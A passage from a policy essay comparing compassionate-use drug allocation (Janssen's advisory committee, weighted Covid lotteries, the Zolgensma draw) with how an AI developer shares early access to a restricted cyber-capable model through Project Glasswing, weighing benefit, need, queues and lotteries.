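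Companies also face pressure from employees asking on behalf of relatives and from politicians and celebrities who contact executives, according to Kearns, Bateman-House and colleagues in *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation*. Mullard, introducing an interview with the NYU ethicist Arthur Caplan, wrote that companies typically decide ad hoc and that personal connections can sway them. Most of these criticisms come from the same small circle at NYU and rest more on known cases than on measurement. Those cases show that influence sometimes works, but not how often it does.

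### The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee

In 2015 Janssen, the drug subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, faced a coming shortage of daratumumab. The drug had done well in trials against multiple myeloma, an incurable cancer of the bone marrow, and many patients who couldn't join the trials were likely to ask for it. After the Hardy case, the company could also expect a public fight over any refusal. According to *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years*, by MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan, Janssen wanted to protect its trials and answer requests fairly and systematically. It asked for help from Caplan, who had worked on rules for allocating transplant organs and had advised the chief executive at the centre of the Hardy case.

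"At first, I thought they [at Janssen] were just trying to outsource a problem", Caplan told The Philadelphia Inquirer, but he added that the law didn't allow that. Janssen would make the final decision, and the committee would advise. Others asked whether Johnson & Johnson wanted to escape liability or improve its image, and some academics feared that NYU would seem to endorse a commercial drug. Klugman's *Cost of Compassionate Use is Simply Too High* described the plan as a reaction to growing publicity.

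NYU chose the members of the Compassionate Use Advisory Committee, or CompAC. Caplan led nine other doctors, ethicists and patient representatives, according to FDAnews' *J&J's Janssen Wants Ethicists' Input on Compassionate Use*. NYU at first kept their names secret, so that neither Janssen's staff nor patients' supporters could lobby them. Janssen paid the administrative costs. The NYU members worked without pay, but some of the others accepted payment.

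Any doctor could apply through Janssen's website, and Janssen screened the requests before the committee saw them. Bateman-House, who later chaired two of the committees that grew out of the pilot, describes the screening in The Hill's *Many patients, little drugs*. If a patient could join a trial, Janssen sent the doctor details of suitable ones. If there were approved treatments the patient hadn't tried, it told the doctor to try those. It refused requests when the drug was too dangerous for the patient, and sent the remaining requests to CompAC.

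The committee's files left out the names of the patient and the doctor, and the patient's location, gender, race and ethnicity. They did include medical information, which doctors supplied in a standard form so that members could compare one patient with another. The committee asked three main questions:

- Would the drug expose the patient to more risk than its potential benefit could justify?
- Did it have some chance of helping?
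- Could the patient expect an appreciable benefit that would last?

If these didn't settle the matter and the drug was in short supply, members could consider the patient's age, whether anyone depended solely on them, and whether they had taken part in a trial. In practice, members favoured younger patients, people with more dependents and former trial participants.

CompAC rejected first come, first served because it would favour patients whose doctors had heard about the drug early, and rejected a lottery because it would ignore differences in how likely patients were to benefit. The objection to a lottery is weaker than it looks, because members admitted that they didn't fully know who would benefit from an experimental drug, and they could have drawn lots among patients with similar prospects. Instead, they used dependents as a tie-breaker, which gave a childless patient a lower chance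 of treatment for a non-medical reason.

The committee members reviewed cases weekly, with advice from independent doctors and Janssen's own scientists. In the first six months they considered 76 requests, not counting patients Janssen had already screened out, and approved 60 (79%). So they were mostly deciding whether the drug suited a patient, and had to choose between suitable patients less often than its scarcity might suggest. After the FDA approved daratumumab in November 2015, supplies grew, and nearly any suitable patient in a country still waiting for approval could get it through the committee.

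An outside firm assessed the pilot and concluded that it had judged requests equitably. Johnson & Johnson extended the model to its other experimental drugs, with separate committees for different fields of medicine, and a non-profit founded in 2017 adapted it for other companies. Johnson & Johnson now reviews most requests in-house and sends CompAC only unusual ones. The committee now spends more of its effort on the plan for each new drug, including the criteria that the company's staff will apply. This is probably a sensible use of ten experts' time, but it means that patients with ordinary requests are now protected by rules that outsiders helped to write rather than by outsiders reviewing each case.

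One Johnson & Johnson employee and two people from NYU, all with a stake in the project, wrote the ten-year review. It gives no figures on who received drugs, and it doesn't compare CompAC's choices with the results of a lottery or of the company deciding alone. But it does show that a company can take outside advice on individual cases for years without ruining its trials or its business, which nobody knew in 2015.

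CompAC could do little about unequal access at the first stage. Hiding a doctor's name from the committee removes any advantage the name would bring, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor never applied. For Covid-19 drugs, *Ethically Allocating COVID-19 Drugs Via Pre-approval Access and Emergency Use Authorization* proposed addressing this unequal access by running treatment programmes at a wide range of hospitals, particularly those serving marginalised groups.

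### The analogy with AI models

Someone who wants AI developers to learn from all this could argue as follows:

1. A private company controls a product that could help people before the public can have it.
2. The company can't or won't supply everyone who asks.
3. Nobody yet knows how safe the product is.
4. Without rules, the well connected get more than their share.
5. Medicine's rules (published policies, outside review, reports of harm, shielded selectors) make access fairer and safer.
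6. So AI developers should adopt similar rules.

The two cases are most alike in that a private company controls access. No American patient has a right to Janssen's drug, and no company had a right to join Project Glasswing. The government's role has been different. The FDA allows almost every request that a company supports, so removing it from the process changed little. The White House, however, opposed access to Mythos Preview for about 70 organisations that Anthropic had already agreed to include. A "right to try" for AI models might have helped those organisations, but it would not have helped any that Anthropic itself had turned down.

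Unapproved drugs and unreleased AI models are scarce for different reasons. A drug company runs short because it makes small batches and its trials come first, and the shortage usually ends when the drug goes on sale. CompAC faced its hardest choices for about six months. Mythos is restricted mainly for fear of misuse, which has no such end date. A developer therefore has to plan for years of choosing among applicants and can't treat a rough early method as temporary.

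Well-connected applicants probably put more pressure on AI developers than on drug companies. A myeloma patient can embarrass Janssen, but a large customer can take its business to another AI developer. That customer may also be a bank or a telephone company with a good case for access, so favouritism would be harder to spot.

The claim that medicine's rules work is the least certain part of the argument. FDA review improves some treatment plans, and doctors can learn where to apply from published policies. The evidence that a shielded committee chooses more fairly comes mostly from people who took part in one. None of these rules has solved the problem of who applies.

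Some of the rules would still be useful with little change. A developer could publish how to apply, how it judges applications and when applicants will hear back. This would take little work and leave the developer free to choose whom to accept. Just as a patient must have no satisfactory alternative, an applicant could be required to show that the public model doesn't meet its needs. The public model would be enough for most law firms but not for many security teams. Users could also have a duty to report harm, provided that the developer didn't cut off their access for reporting honestly. The FDA's treatment of bad outcomes is a good precedent for that protection.

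### Who bears the risk

A patient who takes an unapproved drug bears most of the risk. That is why expanded access relies so heavily on informed consent, and why desperation counts in a patient's favour. Someone with months to live may reasonably accept a danger that a healthier person would not. But if a hospital's Mythos account leaks, the victims are likely to be other organisations and their customers, who did not consent to the risk.

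Need therefore justifies less for model access than it does for drugs. A hospital group with poor security might face criminal attacks every week. In medicine, a patient in a similarly bad position could accept a higher risk. The hospital group's need raises the benefit of giving it access, but doesn't entitle it to accept a risk on behalf of strangers. The developer might do better to scan the group's software itself and share the results with the group.

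The rule about clinical trials is the part of expanded access that best fits AI misuse. It already protects third parties, namely the future patients waiting for an approved drug. The FDA doesn't let a patient waive it, however ill the patient is, and can stop further supply of a drug because of the combined effect of many requests that are each harmless alone. A developer could likewise treat the risk of leaks as a limit on the whole programme that no applicant's consent can lift. It could also apply the rule almost literally, by refusing early access to customers if serving them would delay the safety tests required before general release.

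CompAC's redacted files are harder to copy. The committee could ignore names because a patient's name has no bearing on whether the drug will work, but a developer has to know who an organisation is to decide whether to trust it. The developer could still divide the work as Janssen did, with one team checking identity and security and a second using files without names to compare the benefits of the applicants who passed. This would be imperfect, since a description of a national grid operator may well reveal which operator it is. The first team would also have a great deal of power, just as Janssen's screening settled many cases before CompAC met. But the split would make it harder to favour an applicant for being a big customer.

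Expanded access offers the least guidance on competition between recipients and those left out. When one myeloma patient gets daratumumab, another may have to go without, but the second patient's cancer doesn't grow faster because the first is recovering. Early access to an AI model, however, can leave those without it worse off than if nobody had it. A software company that builds on a new model a month early may take its rivals' customers, and criminals who find one bank's systems repaired may move on to a bank that is still waiting for access. CompAC never had to consider whether approving one patient would harm the others in this way, but an AI developer does, even when it has room for everyone who has applied so far.

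## Giving access where it does the most good

A developer with more applicants than places could give access to the applicants whose use of it would do the most good. This method, called allocation by expected benefit, counts benefits to everyone, including people who never applied. For example, if a volunteer would use the model to repair free software, the benefit to that software's users counts.

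In cybersecurity, the method leads to differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than possible attackers get. The same model can find flaws for people who will fix them or people who will exploit them, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing and has published enough about the results for outsiders to judge parts of it.

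### Estimating the benefit

The benefit of giving a security team access depends on how many people rely on the systems it protects, and on how far the model would lower the chance of a serious attack on them. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of people protected. The figures in this table are invented:

| Applicant | People who rely on it | Fall in the chance of a serious attack | Expected number protected |
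|---|---|---|---|
| A software giant | 100 million | 0.1 percentage points | 100,000 |
| One water company | 50,000 | 6 percentage points | 3,000 |
| A supplier of control software to 500 such water companies | 25 million | 1 percentage point | 250,000 |

The water company has the most to gain per person served, but it serves so few people that giving access to the software giant does more good. Giving access to the supplier does the most good, because each of the supplier's repairs can reach 500 water companies, provided they install it.

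A full estimate would also subtract the expected harm from a leak and any improvement the applicant could have got from tools already on sale. The second subtraction would probably lower the estimate most for large firms, which can afford the best public tools and people who know how to use them.

### Three strategies for differential access

A framework published in 2025 sets out three strategies, which get stricter as a model's cyber abilities get more dangerous:

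- Promote access: the developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as it can, for example by publishing the model or paying defenders to adopt it.
- Manage access: the developer sorts users into tiers. Trusted defenders get more of the capability than the public does, in return for identity checks and monitoring.
- Deny by default: the developer gives the most dangerous capabilities only to a few carefully chosen defenders. Even here, the aim is to put defenders ahead, so refusing everybody would usually be a failure.

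To choose a strategy, the developer scores the model from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) in each area of cyber work. The highest score becomes the overall score, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is rated 5. The developer uses this score as a proxy for risk, which is much harder to measure. The score can be misleading when attackers already have something just as good, so the framework favours promotion once freely downloadable models have caught up.

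The choice of which defenders get access depends partly on what the model does well. A model that is good at finding flaws is most useful to software makers and security researchers, while one that is good at spotting intruders is more useful to the teams that respond to attacks. The framework then rates defenders on how much damage a breach of their systems would cause and how well they could use and protect the model.

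Companies that rate highly on both, such as the makers of major operating systems, are "keystone defenders". They share first priority with organisations like power and water companies, which are critical but often short of security staff. Independent researchers and universities come next. They are good at finding flaws in software that other people depend on, but they are numerous and hard to supervise, so they would probably be the first to lose access if the model became more dangerous.

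The framework gives priority even to a water company that can't use the model, by working through the firms that supply its equipment and monitor its networks. Whoever holds the model could also run simulated attacks on other organisations' systems and tell them the results.

### Glasswing's partners

Anthropic began with something close to deny by default. It named 11 launch partners besides itself in its 7 April statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Seven were large technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, NVIDIA and Broadcom. The others were two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and later said the initial group numbered roughly 50.

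Most of the launch partners are clearly keystone defenders. Apple and Google, for example, make the operating systems on nearly all the world's phones. JPMorganChase is harder to classify because securing a bank's software mainly protects that bank's customers, although a serious failure there could spread to other banks.

The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June came from more than 15 countries. Anthropic said they covered industries that the first group had not represented well, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code numerous other organisations rely on. For all of them, a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic", and for most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

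That test covers only part of the expected benefit. It measures how many people an attack could hurt, the first column of figures in the invented table, but not how much the model would lower the chance of an attack. A company with a billion users and an excellent security team would pass easily, even if Mythos added little to what the team could already do. Anthropic may have considered this privately, but in its announcement it neither said so nor explained how it arrived at the estimate of 100 million.

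Four Comcast employees argue in a piece for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, that no single company can see all the technology that critical infrastructure depends on. They say a developer that chooses partners privately and case by case may leave whole sectors exposed. Comcast, a communications company, has an obvious interest in who gets access, but the gaps Anthropic acknowledged in its first group support the point. The June expansion narrowed those gaps after about eight weeks.

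In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security teams, moving towards managed access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the broadest of the three new tiers accepts applications from critical infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities. Maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply too. Glasswing's members moved to the tier with the fewest safeguards.

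The broadest tier is much more restricted. In Anthropic's tests of multi-stage attacks using Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards on that tier blocked 46 of 50 attempts. This should matter little to a hospital checking its own software, because the hospital doesn't need to rehearse a whole attack.

### What the head start produced

By 22 May, the initial partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

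The later total was much larger. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. This figure came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate seems to assume that the other partners did about as well as those in the survey, but partners with good results had more reason to share them.

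Once a flaw is found, someone has to reproduce it, check that nobody has already fixed it, and write a report. The software's maintainers then have to design and release a repair, called a patch, and users have to install it. Each step takes human time, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching had replaced discovery as the bottleneck.

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse), but by late May few of the findings had led to patches. The model had rated 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical. Human reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 deserved that rating. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

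Maintainers had good reasons for being slow. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Most were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before a flaw becomes public.

By November, that explanation covered less of the backlog. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks its open-source reports. Anthropic had 37,966 findings in all, of which 7,349 appeared in the ledger and 217 carried the status "fixed". Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the status of the rest:

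| Status in Anthropic's ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By the count on Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers patched about 200 more flaws in two months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, noted a dashboard figure of 421 in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the figures, later found that the dashboard listed 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a patch. VulnCheck counted only 15 more fixes than in early September and called the numbers "damning", but it relied on a status that Anthropic doesn't seem to have kept up to date.

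Even the higher figure is only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. In May the dashboard showed 97 patched out of 1,596, or about one in 16, as quoted on a security mailing list (Openwall, 2026). The share had roughly doubled since then, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had also grown, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

VulnCheck's claim about severity was better supported. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A count of serious flaws could therefore be nearly twice as high if it used Claude's ratings instead of the maintainers'.

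VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger had been overstated. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time, or because attackers had easier ways to get in.

When Anthropic announced further help for defenders in October, it wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

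### What the results show about the choice of partners

The figures for fixes are almost no help in judging Anthropic's choice of partners, because the ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds and repairs a flaw in its own product, the repair doesn't appear there. The partners' results come from the survey, and Todd notes that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Dividing 217 fixes by 129,000 discoveries therefore wouldn't give Glasswing's success rate.

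There is fairly good evidence that Mythos Preview helped people find flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have put more effort into the later search, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

This still doesn't show that Anthropic gave the places to the right organisations. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether 50 hospital suppliers would have prevented more harm than the initial 50 partners did. Counting flaws is also a poor way to compare organisations, because one with a lot of old code will find more than one with a small, careful project, even if the small project protects more people.

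Anthropic could have learned more about the effect of access from its June expansion. The organisations that joined then had spent April and May without Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have asked them how many serious flaws they fixed in those months and how long each repair took, then compared their answers with those of the initial partners. The comparison would have been rough because the two groups came from different industries. Admitting similar applicants in random order would have made it much more reliable.

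To test its choice of partners, Anthropic would also need to compare how much different kinds of organisation gained from access. If water companies cut their repair times by more than software firms did, for example, that would be a reason to give water companies more of the next places. Those results would be more useful for allocating places than another count of flaws found.

### The case for starting with widely used software

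Without a comparison group, the choice of partners has to rest on argument. It makes sense if all of the following are true:

1. Attackers will soon have models about as capable as Mythos Preview.
2. Defenders who get such a model first can fix many flaws before then.
3. Repairs to widely used software protect everyone who depends on it, with or without access to the model.
4. The chosen partners can make more of these repairs than the organisations left out, and can keep the model secure.
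5. The repairs prevent more attacks than they make possible.

The prediction about attackers is plausible, since OpenAI reportedly had a similar model by May, though it also restricted access. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the delay for everyone else as a reasonable trade-off for much the same reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison had noticed that respected security specialists were already warning about what models could find.

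The evidence that defenders can use the time well is more mixed. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this speed largely to the customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This supports giving early access to organisations that can make repairs themselves, but it also shows that defenders can do a lot with models anyone can buy.

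### Whether large firms needed the help

Giving scarce places to Apple, Google and Microsoft might seem wasteful. They could have paid for almost any defence on the market, and they had strong reasons to do so, since a serious breach would drive customers away.

But in April, nobody could buy Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval, and the Mozilla results suggest it was far better at this work than the best Claude model then on sale. If Microsoft had waited for access, its users, including hospitals and schools that had no chance of getting access themselves, would have waited longer to benefit. These companies' wealth is a good reason not to subsidise their use of the model, but a weak reason to deny them access.

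The reply gets weaker as public models improve. A large software company may have gained a great deal from Mythos in April but much less by the autumn, once it could do more of the work with public models. A developer should therefore periodically reconsider who gets a place. In October, Anthropic moved all existing Glasswing members into its least restricted tier. This was convenient for the members, but they did not have to show that they still had the most to gain.

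### The weakest links

Another objection is that the places should have gone to small hospitals, local utilities and volunteer maintainers, because they often have the worst defences. One reply is that they all use software made by somebody else. A repair to Windows can protect thousands of hospitals at once, including many that have no security staff and would struggle to use Mythos.

This works only if the hospitals install the repair. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reported that in data from 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of unrepaired serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days. Flaws that firms fix quickly drop out of this count, so it doesn't mean that nearly all flaws stay open that long, but it does show that many repairs arrive late or not at all.

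Better software also can't protect an organisation from its own poor settings. In 2021, attackers got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote-access system that required only a password. Fixing shared software would not have stopped them. Many attacks on power and water systems have relied on similar mistakes, so a utility may benefit more from a visiting engineer than from a supplier's access to Mythos.

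Helping volunteer maintainers should do a lot of good because huge numbers of people use their software, but a model that finds flaws can just give them more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was already spending hours a day on security reports in April. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck reports that of the 34 published, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still awaiting assessment.

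AI might eventually relieve maintainers of some of this work, but in mid-2026 it could not be trusted to write the hardest patches alone. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws. To succeed, a model had to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the software did. Both had low success rates, often closing only some of the routes or passing the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws, so the models may do much better on routine ones.

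The weak links therefore have a strong claim to help, but often not to pre-release access. In October, Anthropic started sending engineers to organisations that run critical infrastructure and offering free scans to open-source projects. Neither requires the recipient to hold an account with loosened safeguards. The scans will help most if someone checks the findings before maintainers receive them. By 8 October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all the findings. Paying people to check and repair flaws may now do more good than giving another team the means to find them.

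### Patches that help attackers

A patch can show attackers where a flaw was. They compare the old version of the software with the new one, work out what the change was for, and attack users who haven't updated. A model like Mythos makes this much faster, as Anthropic showed with its 31-minute attack on an already disclosed Windows flaw. A programme that produces thousands of patches could therefore put users who are slow to update in more danger than if nobody had found the flaws.

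The reply is that the flaws were there already, and attackers with similar models would have found many of them anyway. Whether a patch does more good than harm depends on how likely that was, and on how many users install the patch in time. Suppose that attackers have a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw on their own, in which case they can attack every user. A patch raises the chance that they learn of the flaw to 80%, but they can then attack only users who haven't installed it. The patch reduces the expected number of victims if:

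share of users without the patch × 80% < 20%

For the patch to do more good than harm, at least three-quarters of users need to install it before the attacks begin. If rival models raise attackers' chance of finding the flaw on their own to 60%, just over a quarter is enough. The objection is therefore strongest early in a head start, when few attackers could have found the flaws themselves. This calculation makes patching look somewhat worse than it is, because it leaves out later attacks, from which users with the patch remain safe.

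Developers can reduce the danger by holding back the technical details of a flaw. Anthropic's policy is to wait about 45 days after a patch is available before publishing them, which gives users time to update, though attackers can still study the patch itself. A cloud company can avoid much of this problem when it fixes software that runs only on its own machines, because it can install the patch everywhere at once and outsiders never see the code. The maker of a hospital device may have to wait months for every hospital to update. If both would protect the same number of people, giving access to the cloud company is likely to do more good at first, and the device maker will need help installing patches as well as finding flaws.

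## Need, queues and lotteries

If a developer always gives places to the applicants who would do the most good with them, a small hospital may never get one, however much it needs help. Doctors and ethicists have argued for decades about whether it is fair to allocate livers and ventilators this way. Most combine benefit with need and equal chances. A large American hospital system tried such a combination on real patients during the Covid-19 pandemic.

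### Principles for scarce medicine

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sorted the usual proposals into eight principles with four aims:

| Aim | Principles | Problem with using them alone |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people equally | Lottery; first come, first served | A lottery gives someone who would gain four months the same chance as someone who would gain 40 years. A queue favours the wealthy and well connected. |
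| Favour the worst off | Sickest first; youngest first | The sickest may gain very little. Strict priority by age puts a baby ahead of a 20-year-old. |
| Produce the most benefit | Save the most lives; save the most years of life | It doesn't matter who benefits, so an extra year counts the same for someone who has already had 80. |
| Promote or reward social usefulness | Future usefulness; past contribution | People disagree about who is useful, and finding out can be intrusive. |

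"Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions" argues against relying on any one principle because each leaves out something important. A principle with only that fault can still be combined with others, so the paper keeps lotteries. It rejects first come, first served because it lets wealth and connections influence the result. It also rejects treating the sickest first, since a patient whose liver is failing slowly may end up worse off than today's emergency case, and there may be no liver available by then.

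Their proposal, the complete lives system, combines the youngest-first principle, both measures of benefit, and lotteries between roughly equal patients. In a public health emergency, it also considers future usefulness. The system gives people aged about 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment. Critics objected that it discriminates against children and gives too little guidance in central cases. *Against Exclusive Survivalism* (Persad, 2021) still defends counting age, on the grounds that if only the chance of survival mattered, a hospital might have to toss a coin between a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old for its last ventilator.

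Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources*, consider cases where the principles don't determine the choice. Two options may be equally good, nobody may know which is better, or each may be better in some ways with neither better overall. They argue that a lottery is morally required in these cases if there isn't enough for everyone and fairness demands an impartial choice. On this view, a lottery is used only after the reasons for choosing one person over another have been exhausted.

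Age has no obvious counterpart among organisations that want an AI model, but the rest of the argument applies fairly well. One difference is that computing time, unlike a donor heart, can be divided. A lottery gives equal chances where equal shares are impossible, so a developer needs one only when something else, such as the risk of leaks, limits how many organisations it can admit.

### Who is worst off?

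In medicine, the worst off might be the sickest people or those who have had the fewest years of life. For AI access, the phrase could mean the organisations least able to defend themselves, those with the least money, or those most exposed to attack. These three invented applicants show how much depends on the choice:

| Applicant | Security staff | Yearly security budget | Serious attack attempts per month |
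|---|---|---|---|
| Town water company | None | $60,000, for a contractor | 2 |
| Free-software project | Six expert volunteers | $5,000 | 10 |
| Hospital group | 25 | $4 million | 300 |

The water company is least able to defend itself, the software project has the least money, and the hospital group is the most exposed. If a developer had promised to help the worst off and had only one place to give, it would still have to decide which of these measures defines "worst off".

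Lack of money is the weakest of these claims to early access, because the developer can cut the price instead. Exposure has the same fault as treating the sickest first. The hospital group may be stopping nearly all of its 300 attacks, while a single attack could ruin the water company. Being unable to defend oneself is probably closest to what most people mean by need, but an organisation with no security staff may not be able to use the model either.

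Need is best used to choose between capable applicants. If two hospitals would use the model equally well, the developer can reasonably choose the one with weaker defences, even if the expected benefit is slightly smaller.

A developer also has to measure need in a way that applicants can't easily manipulate. Persad and colleagues note that some transplant centres misrepresented their patients' health to get organs for them. If weak security improved an applicant's chances, some firms would exaggerate their weaknesses, and others would benefit from having neglected security. Facts such as public ownership or the income of the area served are harder to fake.

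### First come, first served

A queue usually favors people who hear about it early and can act quickly, even though it is easy to run and looks neutral. *Going the Extra Mile* describes this pattern when too many families want a place in a children's cystic fibrosis trial. Research teams that take the first families to call tend to get those who already know a lot about trials, and such knowledge is strongly linked to income and education.

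Queues for AI models are likely to favour large customers in the same way. A bank that spends millions with a developer may hear about a new programme from its account manager, and its lawyers can complete the application that afternoon. A public hospital may find out from the news and then need its board's permission to apply. Lavinda's university IT service had given no substantive reply after 18 days, and a popular queue could have filled up by then.

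Queues were common during the pandemic. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* found 33 American states that had published how they distributed remdesivir, an antiviral drug. Some sent it to hospitals on request or first come, first served. *An Ethical Framework for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Medications for COVID 19* (2020) advised against this because it disadvantages people who face barriers to seeking care, and recommended random selection when a drug is very scarce.

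Queues do have advantages. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that a queue takes account of how long people have waited and, if supply is steady, eventually reaches everyone. In surveys, the public has rated queues as fairer than lotteries. Some philosophers argue that a queue gives people equal chances if the person running it doesn't know who will arrive first. Bond and colleagues reply that fairness shouldn't depend on ignorance when a truly random method is available.

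That defence is even weaker for AI access, because the developer decides when to announce a programme and whom to tell first. Being served eventually is also little comfort if the public can use the model by then. A developer can remove the race to apply first by announcing an application period in advance and treating all applications received during it as simultaneous, but it then needs another way to choose among the applicants.

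### Drug lotteries

When remdesivir ran short in spring 2020, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) held a daily lottery across 21 of its hospitals. White, McCreary and colleagues (2022), in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics*, believed it was the first weighted lottery for scarce treatments in clinical medicine. It worked like this:

1. An automated report listed every newly admitted patient with Covid-19, so patients didn't depend on their doctors to put them forward.
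2. The allocation team confirmed with each patient's doctor that the patient was eligible.
3. The team worked out the patient's chance, starting from the supply of the drug divided by the expected number of patients. Living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood raised the chance by a quarter, and so did having a frontline essential job. The team halved it for patients likely to die of another condition within a year. It later did the same for patients on ventilators, after evidence emerged that the drug helped them less.
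4. Staff who couldn't see the patient's demographic details generated a random number from 1 to 100. A patient with a 75% chance got the drug if the number was 75 or lower.

For example, when the starting chance was 50%, a nurse's aide from a poor neighbourhood had a chance of 50% × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 75%.

UPMC had 55 courses of the drug for 93 eligible patients over 24 days. The lottery's weights raised essential workers' average chance of receiving it from 47% to 60%, and that of patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods from 48% to 57%. They lowered the chance for patients near the end of life from 42% to 26%. Black and White patients received the drug at almost the same rate, 61% and 59%. There were too few patients to measure precisely how much the weights changed who was treated, but the results show that busy hospitals can run such a lottery.

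Because each patient had a separate draw, nobody had to wait for a group of patients to form. But UPMC couldn't know exactly how many would win. It set the chances slightly high so that none of the drug would go unused, and had none left for the last three days.

UPMC held its next lottery in December 2021, when it had 450 doses of an antibody treatment to protect people with severely weakened immune systems and 10,834 people in the highest-risk group. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) explains that people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries instead of one. They made up 29% of the winners, compared with about 17% in simulated draws with equal chances.

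But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 didn't answer repeated calls, and 46 turned out to be ineligible at the time. Only three of the 41 Black winners were treated. UPMC had offered free doses, help with transport and 22 places to get the injection, so removing practical barriers was not enough.

### The Zolgensma lottery

The best-known and most unpopular drug lottery was for Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy (SMA). In SMA, the nerve cells that control the muscles die. Euronews (2020) reported the drug's American price as $2.1 million, the highest of any medicine at the time. Its maker, a subsidiary of Novartis, had only one licensed factory. In January 2020 the subsidiary began offering up to 100 free doses that year to children under two in countries that hadn't yet approved the drug.

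Doctors applied for their patients. According to Novartis (2020), an outside company then held a blinded draw every two weeks, and children who were not selected entered the next one if still eligible. Novartis said it had consulted an independent ethics committee and that random selection avoided favouring any child or country.

SMA Europe, which campaigns for people with spinal muscular atrophy, objected in *AVXS-101 (Zolgensma®) to be made available globally through a controversial programme* (2019) that a blind draw would replace proper medical assessment. It also complained that Novartis had not involved recognised specialists or European patient organisations, and was alarmed that thousands of babies would have to "compete with each other for a life-saving treatment". Five European governments issued a joint statement about the programme, and Novartis said it would consider changes.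 *Combination Therapy with Nusinersen and Onasemnogene Abeparvovec-xioi in Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports that the programme was renewed, with another 100 doses planned for 2021.

The complaint about competition applies to any way of sharing out 100 doses among thousands of children, since a committee of specialists would also have turned most of them down. The complaint about medical assessment is stronger, because children could enter whether or not they had already had another treatment. A child with no other therapy therefore had the same chance as one already receiving some help. Novartis could have asked specialists which differences mattered and weighted the draw accordingly.

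### Lotteries for clinical trials

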